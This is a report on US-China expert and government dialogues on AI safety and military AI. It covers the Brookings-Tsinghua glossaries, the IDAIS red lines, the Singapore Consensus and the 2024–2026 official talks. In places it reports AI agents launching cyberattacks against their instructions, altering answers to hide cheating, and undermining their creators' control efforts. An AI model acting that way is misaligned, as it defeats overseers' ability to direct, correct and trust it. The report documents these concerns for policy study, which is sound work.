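| **Loss of control** | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. | The system does not work towards the goals that people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. |

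The crew of a drone designed to destroy radars might send it towards a stretch of coast, where it circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. The crew can call the drone back but does not have to approve the attack. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not an "unacceptable" weapon under the Chinese one, because the crew can stop it and it attacks only radars.

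Suppose China offers to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons, and American officials take this to mean autonomous weapons as they define them. They would think China had offered to give up the drone, when it had offered to give up only weapons with all five characteristics, which few commanders would want anyway. If American officials later saw the drone in Chinese service, they might conclude that China had cheated, although it had kept its word as it understood it.

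The Chinese definition can be stricter than the American one. The same drone could meet the American standard for meaningful human control if a trained crew made an informed decision to launch it, but fail the Chinese standard because nobody confirms the target before the drone dives. CISS notes, however, that scholars coined "meaningful human control" and that it isn't an official Chinese military term, so the stricter wording is weak evidence of what the Chinese military requires.

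The definition of "loss of control" matters for the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in 2026. The Chinese entry for the term includes cases in which extremists use an AI system to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which Americans would normally call misuse. If the governments promised to warn each other about any "loss of control", they could disagree about whether such a case required a warning.

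The glossaries also show how the understandings of 2024 relate to earlier government positions. A Chinese paper submitted to the United Nations in 2022 already required acceptable autonomous weapons to respect distinction and proportionality, and a Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On the first two points, then, the experts had mostly established that the governments' existing positions were compatible.

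Both teams published their first glossaries in 2024. The Chinese version had 26 numbered entries, ranging from robots and machine learning to the chain of command. The Americans added nine terms in March 2025:

- catastrophic risk and existential risk
- AI controllability and AI governability
- intentional escalation and unintentional escalation
- out-of-control AI-powered military crisis
- strategic stability
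- dual-use technology.

They added one more term on 20 January 2026. It was almost certainly "loss of control", since CISS published its own entry on that term the same day.

Some of the glossary's new definitions may surprise specialists. The Americans call a risk existential if it would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population or make at least half of global infrastructure or habitable land unusable. Scholars usually reserve the word for human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, so without the glossary, a Chinese reader of an American paper might assume the stronger meaning.

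A glossary made from public documents cannot reveal how either military operates. China has also published less than the United States. Schneider said in 2025 that the United States had released policies on military AI, while participants were still waiting for similar documents from China. For some terms, the Chinese team therefore had little to report except the views of its own scholars.

Members of the two delegations have used the same side-by-side format for longer papers. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposed which triggers of a military AI crisis and which responses the two countries should try to govern first. Xiao (2025) replied under the same title, praising the scheme but warning that strategic rivalry made genuine dialogue difficult.

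### Other channels

Participants in a second series of dialogues on military AI have tried to write a common text. They met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official talks in Geneva. For *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, DefenseScoop interviewed two of the Americans: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who did not want to be named.

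The former official said the Chinese participants had at first wanted to discuss general principles. The Americans responded with role-playing exercises. In one, an AI-enabled weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" killed a pilot from the other country by mistake. The players soon realised that nobody would believe the death was a mistake unless the country responsible could show how it had tested the weapon. A warning about a runaway AI system would meet the same disbelief.

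The group therefore turned to testing standards. Some sessions were tense. When the group discussed how often a weapon could acceptably fail, one Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75% and, when challenged, asked whether that would mean "One dead American?" The former official thought the remark might have been a joke.

The Thailand meeting was meant to complete the proposed standards. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a December 2024 white paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, which probably contains the finished standards. The organisation INHR, which published the full text, seems to have convened the talks. The white paper recommends 22 practices, such as testing weapons under conditions close to those of real use and planning for catastrophic errors in strategic command systems.

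The need to agree on a common text weakened the white paper's recommendation on accidents. The former official had wanted a country to investigate a serious accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault, but the white paper says only that governments should "consider" setting standards for such investigations. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries avoid this problem because nobody has to compromise on the wording, but they make no recommendations to governments.

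AI companies have held their own talks with Chinese experts. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met them in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times later revealed the meetings, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* relayed its report. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. Participants discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. One attendee said the organisers had first briefed the White House and the British and Chinese governments.

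Despite that headline, the large Chinese AI companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and Google DeepMind was briefed but stayed away, according to DailyAI. The Western participants could therefore talk about how their employers tested models, while most of the Chinese participants worked for institutions that could only advise Chinese developers. A separate series of dialogues between leading scientists on extreme risks from AI began that October.

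By September 2026, these meetings were part of what NPR described as a sprawling network, much of which covered other subjects as well as AI.

- The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs several Track II dialogues, including the one on the digital economy.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies runs a dialogue on economics that includes AI.
- The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is home to Singer (2026), who convenes talks between American and Chinese AI experts and argued before the Beijing summit that 2026 was a much better time for official talks than 2024.
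- The Asia Society takes part in the Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023.
- CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four rounds on AI between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026).

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told NPR about several further discussions in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. The organisers did not expect a public consensus, and Sacks thought people spoke more candidly as a result. Fewer people may take part than the number of channels suggests, at least on the Chinese side, since Tsinghua is involved in the Brookings talks, the Geneva meetings and the European series.

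### How organisers try to limit the risks

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most detailed advice for organisers. It draws on handbooks for Track II diplomacy and on earlier meetings of scientists about nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. Guest, Aird and Heide had limited experience of AI safety dialogues, and they wrote mainly for technical experts discussing AI systems that escape human control.

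Brookings and Tsinghua's choice of topic conflicts with the advice of Guest and colleagues, who suggest not dwelling on military uses because people tend to think about national security as a contest. A participant who hears how dangerous AI could be may go home convinced mainly that it is powerful and that their own country needs more of it. Guest and colleagues say they have seen people react this way.

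A dialogue about military AI cannot follow that advice, but it can choose military problems that neither side wants, as the war games do by concentrating on accidents. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who works on cybersecurity, gave another reason to favour technical questions. Talks on cyberspace had concentrated on norms for responsible state behaviour, but compliance is hard to verify, so governments accused each other of breaking the norms. Lu thought AI safety offered more common ground because no country wants an AI system to get out of control.

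Expert dialogues can leak useful knowledge. Guest and Williams point out that a participant may reveal a country's capabilities on purpose, to build trust, or by accident while talking about where companies are investing. Guest and colleagues recommend a clear rule against sharing technical details and suggest inviting people who are likely to respect it. Organisers might also leave out researchers who build the most advanced systems, unless the discussion needs them. The glossaries carry little risk of leaks because they rely on published documents, while meetings with company staff, such as those in Geneva, carry more.

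Guest and colleagues think dialogues add little to the spread of technical knowledge, since researchers already publish papers and speak at conferences. Their argument does not cover espionage, which Guest and Williams also set aside. The former official in the Thailand series assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster.

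A dialogue loses its value if people see it as one side's project or propaganda. Guest and colleagues therefore advise taking money only from funders without a strong political position, and meeting on neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland. They cite the Pugwash Conferences, Cold War meetings of scientists that lost credibility in the United States because many Americans considered a major donor sympathetic to communism.

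Even a private foundation may have its own message. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, opened the 2025 webinar by promoting the slogan "no harm to citizens", just after Kahl had stressed that Brookings was independent and that the speakers' views were their own.

Organisers have less control over what participants say afterwards. In the CISS report of June 2026, Xiao cited the dialogues as evidence of cooperation, described China as open to talks on AI safety and called for "a shift in mindset" in Washington. Americans also present their own side favourably, as Schneider did when contrasting the two countries' openness about military policy. An agreed public summary can help. According to Guest and colleagues, it can also show developers in each country that experts in the other are worried too, which gives them less reason to assume that their precautions will go unmatched.

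Guest and colleagues favour the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak freely, but it leaves outsiders with no record to check a participant's account against. A partial solution is to publish the participants' names and conclusions but not the discussion. After an off-the-record meeting of its digital economy dialogue, NCUSCR published a list of the delegates and their recommendations (NCUSCR, 2025).

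Guest and colleagues want participants who hold a range of views about the other country, including hawkish ones. They also want people who will follow the rules, look beyond official positions and try to solve the problem. These aims can conflict, because someone who thinks the talks are naive is unlikely to approach them that way. The talks therefore risk attracting only people who already support them. Critics may also accuse participants of helping an adversary, which would weaken the participants' influence at home.

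Inviting other countries makes a meeting look less like a contest between two powers. But of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, all except the United States, China and India are clear American allies, so inviting more countries can leave the Chinese outnumbered. Organisers also have to decide how often to change the participants, because keeping the same people builds stronger relationships but limits how many people make contacts.

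Briefings reach some of the people who would never attend a dialogue. The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. But those officials heard about the meeting from people who already believed in it. Good organisation probably does less to reduce this risk than any of the others.

Participants may misjudge whether someone is speaking for a government. An American may take a Chinese professor's personal opinion for a message from Beijing, or mistake a real message for an opinion. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, which affects both what they can say and how others interpret it. They advise facilitators to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves. Participants should also understand how little influence some of their counterparts have, so that they do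 not feel deceived when a government or company acts differently from what its experts said.

Language adds to the confusion. Shanahan recalled that when Americans said "system", the Chinese might say "platform", and the two groups misunderstood each other until they put their definitions in writing. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an interpreter has to decide each time whether a speaker means accidents or attacks. The word is translated as "Security" in the English name of CISS but as "Safety" in the title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework.

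Guest and colleagues recommend interpreters who know machine learning as well as both languages. Inviting only fluent English speakers would be simpler, but it would exclude some of the people most worth hearing. American participants cannot learn from an interpreter or a glossary whether a Chinese colonel's remark has official approval. They have to judge this from what they know of the speaker and from whether the Chinese government later says the same thing.

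## The scientists' dialogues on extreme AI risks

A group of leading AI scientists has held five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since October 2023. At each one, participants have agreed on a statement and signed it, so outsiders can see what the Chinese and Western signatories accepted. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams, by contrast, published nothing for years so that their members could speak freely. The IDAIS scientists worry less about military uses of AI than about systems that could help someone kill on a vast scale or that could escape human control.

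### How a meeting becomes a statement

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, but according to Tsinghua AIR, only some of them signed the statement.

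The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the dialogues with different partners each time. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the first meeting, founded the forum inside the research organisation FAR.AI, and it became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the project's own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

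Participants write the statement at the meeting and then take it to people with power. In Beijing in March 2024, they finished it on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), though this is the organisers' account. In Venice that September, the scientists worked on their text for the first half of the meeting, before policy experts arrived to discuss it, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

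The participants had only two or three days to write a plan for regulating AI worldwide, so they probably brought some of the content with them. Heide also co-wrote Guest and colleagues' guide for organisers, which was published on 31 October 2023, the same day as the first statement. Guest and colleagues suggested that dialogues discuss well-known AI governance proposals: licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and the tracking of large computing clusters. The signatories of the first statement similarly called for registration of powerful models, outside audits and monitoring of large data centres. Their signatures therefore show that senior Chinese scientists would endorse existing proposals, which is useful to know even if the meeting produced no new ideas.

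### From alarm to red lines

The Oxford statement was mainly a warning by its 19 signatories that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Besides the four founders, the signatories included Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

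The scientists asked AI companies to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. They also recommended setting red lines but did not yet name any. If a system crossed one, its operator would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. Nobody could do this for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) were already free to download. The London signatories acknowledged this problem in 2026, when they described such releases as irreversible.

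The Beijing meeting supplied the missing list. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner of the Turing Award, joined the founders, as did Fu Ying, who had helped to start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Two signatories held senior posts at Chinese AI developers: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. They argued that scientists and governments had helped to prevent nuclear war and now needed to coordinate again. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines:

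1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also new systems "of similar or greater abilities".
2. Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. Assisting weapon development. No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Nor should it breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
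4. Cyberattacks. No system should have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. Deception. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

Enforcing the other lines depends on the fifth, because a test reveals little about a system that can hide its abilities from the testers. The second line prohibits conduct, but the first, fourth and fifth prohibit abilities, so a developer could cross those three even if its system never misbehaved. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, and the signatories called for precise tests before any system came close to a line.

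Some systems may now be close to crossing these lines. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio said that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks against their instructions and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how much damage counts as serious, and no institution has the authority to decide. The first line may be crossed next. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research. Read literally, the Beijing text requires humans both to approve such research and to assist in it, so a company that only approved it would cross the line.

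The Beijing signatories wanted governments to start registering large models and training runs immediately. They also proposed barring a country from selling AI on global markets unless an international audit found that its regulations met a common standard. Developers would have to show, by experiment or even mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the red lines.

### Venice and the Safety Assurance Framework

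The third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it whoever pays for it. They asked states to cooperate on it separately from their competition over AI capabilities. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed, as did Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Ong Chen Hui, an executive at a Singaporean government agency, also signed, so the label "Track II", which means unofficial diplomacy, is slightly inaccurate.

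IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

The first is a set of emergency preparedness agreements. National AI safety authorities would meet in a new international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 covers a small part of this, and only for their two countries.

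The second, the Safety Assurance Framework, would require developers to show that a powerful model is safe before they release it. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Scientists and governments agree on red lines, then set early-warning thresholds below them. A threshold is a level of ability at which a model might be near a line.
2. Developers test their models regularly. A model below every threshold needs only limited testing.
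3. If a model passes a threshold, its developer must write a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For the most advanced systems it also covers the company itself, including whether staff have incentives to ignore problems.
4. Independent auditors examine the developer's systems and records and talk to its staff. A government could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release.
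5. After release, the developer and the authorities keep watching the model. Automatic checks shut it down if someone uses it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.
6. Countries recognise each other's frameworks, which may differ in detail.

Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can break into ordinary office networks without help. The model has not crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, but it has crossed a lower threshold. The company would have to estimate how often its safeguards would fail against a determined criminal and convince experts with no stake in the launch that the estimate was sound. Reporting that the model had refused a thousand harmful requests would not be enough.

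Engineers write safety cases for other dangerous technologies, but nobody had a reliable way to write one for advanced AI. The signatories admitted that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. The framework might therefore have stopped the release of the most advanced models if it were applied strictly, while applying it loosely would have meant accepting arguments that nobody could really check.

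The third proposal was to fund the missing research, including research on how states could check claims made by developers and other states. In the official text, the funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The version Gardels reprinted in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets that fraction at one-third.

Futurism criticised the Venice signatories for being much clearer about remedies than about risks. The complaint is fair if one reads the statement alone, but the framework relies on the Beijing red lines to define the risks.

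### Dangers already present

The scientists had previously treated deception as a future problem, but at their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found that much of the statement echoed earlier ones but that this claim conveyed greater urgency. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement. Other signatories included Hinton, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

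The Shanghai signatories made three demands.

- Developers should test advanced models before release and monitor them afterwards. NetEase adds that this included assessments by third parties, the ability to switch a model off at any time, and mandatory disclosure of risks.
- Countries should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards at the end.

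The new red lines were to cover actions that AI must never take, whereas several of the Beijing lines had covered abilities. The change may have been practical, because developers could still promise to control what their models did even if it was getting too late to keep the models from gaining such abilities.

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders among the signatories. This time the scientists concentrated on what people could do with AI. They warned that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. They wrote that some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still prevent harm to society as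 a whole.

They based the forecast on what frontier systems could already do. The best were completing in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. An attack that shuts down a hospital or a power grid once required a well-resourced organisation. The full statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls on the United States and China in particular to coordinate.

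To guard against cyberattacks, the London signatories wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure and learn to test frontier models themselves. They proposed that governments and developers set thresholds that trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release, and write them into a "legal compact" because voluntary promises were not enough. Network defenders would get a new model early so that they could fix vulnerable systems before others could use it to attack them. Developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous models.

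The scientists expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, AI systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at tasks such as solving laboratory problems. The signatories asked governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. They also said that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, since they cannot add controls after release.

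The forecast covers the year ending in April 2027. Anthropic had already decided not to release its Mythos model to the public for fear of misuse, according to CARE (2026), a British Christian charity. CARE also reported that in June the Trump administration blocked foreign nationals from using Fable, a later Anthropic model. Such a rule keeps a dangerous tool from foreign criminals, but also from a Chinese engineer trying to protect a hospital. The London plan for early access would need an exception that the US government might not want to grant.

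### Progress or retreat?

The table compares the five statements.

| Meeting | Danger stressed | Main duty for developers | Joint task for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oxford, 2023** | Misuse soon, loss of control later | Register models, accept audits and spend a third of R&D on safety | Begin an international coordination process |
| **Beijing, 2024** | AI that nears or surpasses human intelligence | Show that a system will not cross five red lines | Audit national rules and enforce the lines |
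| **Venice, 2024** | Catastrophe that could come at any time | Make a safety case above set thresholds | Create a body of safety authorities and plan for emergencies |
| **Shanghai, 2025** | Systems that deceive their developers | Test before release and monitor afterwards | Agree on verifiable limits to AI behaviour |
| **London, 2026** | Cyberattacks within a year, then biological attacks | Delay dangerous releases and control access | Share information on threats and coordinate DNA screening |

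The London statement could be read as a retreat because it drops earlier proposals for red lines, a set share of spending for safety and an international enforcement body. It mentions loss of control, the original reason for the dialogues, only once, near the end. Agreement about terrorists and criminals, the easiest subject for the two governments, is also weak evidence that either country would limit its own most advanced systems.

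The London demands, on the other hand, are specific enough for an official to carry out. Some are costly, since a company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival. The advice on open-weight models would heavily affect Chinese developers, many of which publish their weights, while identity checks suit American companies that keep theirs private. The Beijing list of red lines already included weapons and cyberattacks, and in London the scientists worked out those two in detail. Some defences against such misuse would also help against loss of control, because an AI system that can break into a power company for a criminal could also do it unprompted, as Bengio's account to the Security Council suggests.

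The organisers also gave each meeting a different theme, such as enforcement for Venice and deception for Shanghai, so the sequence is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The London meeting looks like progress on misuse and a pause on everything else. It brought the scientists close to what the governments were willing to discuss, since Bessent gave the official talks much the same aim a month later.

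### What the signatures show

Organisers invite people who already worry about AI, much as Guest and colleagues advise. An IDAIS statement therefore gives a government little evidence of whether Chinese scientists in general fear losing control of AI, because the organisers could have found 20 or 30 signatories whether or not that fear was common. The statements do show that the fear is not limited to Westerners, and that eminent people from both countries can accept the same detailed demands.

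Few signatories come from the companies that build frontier models. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists none at Oxford and only two at each of the next three meetings, not counting advisers. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed at any of the four meetings. Most of the people who would have to delay a release or pay for a safety case have not agreed to do so.

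Zhang Peng's signature on the Beijing statement is more informative than Hinton's or Yao's. The statement asked firms to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and Zhang's company, Zhipu, would have had to find the money. Hinton and Yao risked little by signing because they have secure reputations and no AI company to run. Zhang's signature did not, however, commit Zhipu to anything.

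Signing has different consequences for Chinese participants who work for institutions close to the state. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the second meeting, and its chairman signed the text. Guest and colleagues describe the academy as a quasi-government organisation that also develops frontier models. Its leaders are less free than a Berkeley professor to sign what they like. Their signatures may reveal less about their private opinions, but they suggest that the authorities could at least tolerate the text.

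The signed London statement differs slightly between English and its official Chinese translation. The English version refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, probably by mistake. The definitions of non-state actors also differ, which could matter more. The English definition includes any "non-governmental entities" able and willing to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers people acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's orders therefore fits only the English definition.

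The organisers and their supporters have a reasonable reply. Guest and colleagues wanted participants in such a meeting to agree on what their own institutions should do and then press for it at home, not to serve as an opinion poll. Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, saw the distance from industry as a strength. He argued that commercial and military pressure had put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who knew the technology from the inside could correct this. His model was the Pugwash Conferences.

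A small group of concerned scientists can also grow. Singer traces China's interest in AI safety to a few scientists in the late 2010s, whose concerns helped lead to the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In October 2026, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). People who sign open letters are self-selected too, but there are now many more of them than the Safe AI Forum could invite to a meeting.

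*Pacing the Frontier* also weakens the objection about companies. More than a thousand of their employees shared enough of the scientists' fears to sign it publicly, so the shortage of company names on the IDAIS statements probably does not mean that people in the industry disagree. However, the employees asked for less than the scientists did. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not say when anyone should use them.

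### The Singapore Consensus

A month after the London meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, Singapore's government brought together a broader group for its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The meeting produced a report on research priorities, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). All four founders of IDAIS sat on its steering committee, so it does not independently confirm their views. But the committee also included the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the people listed in the report include a Huawei employee and a member of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

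The organisers wanted public and private investment in safety research to keep up with the technology. They noted that revenue from frontier models had grown by more than 400% in a year and that safety incidents were affecting millions of users. The first edition, published in 2025, had divided the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

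The two groups overlap most on the science. The safety cases proposed in Venice would need better ways to measure risk, and making systems safe by design, as demanded in Shanghai, would also take research. The Singapore Consensus appeals to the companies partly because it proposes research rather than limits. A developer can endorse every research priority and still release its next model on schedule, while the London proposals might require it to delay the release.

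## Government talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

The unofficial dialogues had been running for four years before the two governments agreed to hold their own talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president, and then let the talks lapse. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived them in Beijing in May 2026, then discussed AI again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

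Governments usually publish separate accounts of such meetings, called readouts. If a point appears in both readouts, both governments are willing to defend it in public. A point that appears in only one may still be accurate, but the other government can deny it.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The White House linked the talks to the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese readout gave no specific purpose and listed the talks with other exchanges, such as a working group on illegal drugs. Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, which they held on 14 May 2024.

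The two delegations were very different, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology and geopolitics newsletter Geopolitechs. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side, although other offices usually handle technical negotiations on AI. China's science and industry ministries, state planning agency and internet regulator took part in supporting roles.

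American technology specialists faced Chinese diplomats who specialised in the United States. Geopolitechs argues that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel on risk and misuse. If so, China gained something from the meeting even if it produced none of the results the Americans needed.

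At the meeting, the Americans complained about the "misuse" of AI, including by China, but gave no details in public. They probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the chip controls. They also disagreed with the Americans about who should govern AI worldwide. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role. American officials did not endorse this, and preferred to speak of building "global consensus" rather than of rules or standards.

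The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no joint project.

In a Brookings podcast in July 2026, Ryan Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve, and he wanted officials to settle both before the next round.

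The governments that held the meeting described it more favorably at the time. The American readout presented open channels on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition", a standard that one calm conversation can meet. Geopolitechs likewise saw the Geneva meeting as "setting up the table" and thought it meaningful that the two sides could discuss AI safety calmly at all.

The choice of delegations and the complaints in both readouts support Hass's point about expectations. But Hass was not in government in 2024, and he takes part in an unofficial dialogue whose supporters say it does this kind of groundwork. Even with better preparation, the talks might have achieved little on chips, because the Americans did not want to bargain over them.

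### The nuclear statement and a two-year gap

The two governments agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place. At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced the agreement, and the official Chinese summary included the same point. Experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had reached a similar understanding that spring.

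Geopolitechs describes the Lima statement as the two leaders' first formal agreement that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The statement did not require either country to give up a weapon or reveal how its command system worked. This may explain why the leaders could agree on it even though their officials never managed a second meeting.

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in restarting the dialogue, although many people had expected him to do so. Its negotiations with China on AI were mostly about chips and computing power. The Geneva channel was also easy to drop because there had been only one meeting and the White House staff who ran it had worked for Biden.

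New models seem to have changed the administration's mind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, discussing the planned talks on CNBC in May 2026, cited a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos and predicted similar jumps at OpenAI and Google.

Bessent also said the Chinese were "substantially behind" but had a very advanced industry, which made the two countries the world's AI superpowers. Chinese commentators instead attributed the American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

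### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing that month. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments. The White House had not yet formally announced the agreement.

Trump was less definite in a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs reproduces. Asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he replied "That could be". He said guardrails were difficult to propose "when we are competing with each other", but also that "we want to have some". According to Trump, Xi had been "very surprised" by American progress in AI. The Chinese spokesperson's account did not mention any such reaction.

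China confirmed that there would be a dialogue but said only that it would promote the development and governance of AI. Bessent described a narrower purpose, a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but the White House had not yet confirmed a formal dialogue.

Hass thought the announcement created pressure to act because both leaders knew they would meet again in September. Little progress was visible over the summer. In July another Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026). On 7 September the Chinese government said only that the two sides were in communication about it.

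### New York, September 2026

The new dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic talks with the United States, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part.

AI was on the agenda alongside more urgent business. A truce that capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20% would expire on 10 November. The United States also wanted more reliable supplies of rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

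The American account centred on a channel for raising concerns about AI. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported that officials had discussed one. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on an "incident line" and that senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Chinese news report *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (ifeng, 2026).

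The Chinese account gave more detail about who was in charge. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that He and Bessent, as the leads for their countries, had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultation mechanism, and that follow-up work would go through the same mechanism. The ministry did not mention an incident line, so only the American side had announced one so far.

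### Washington, September 2026

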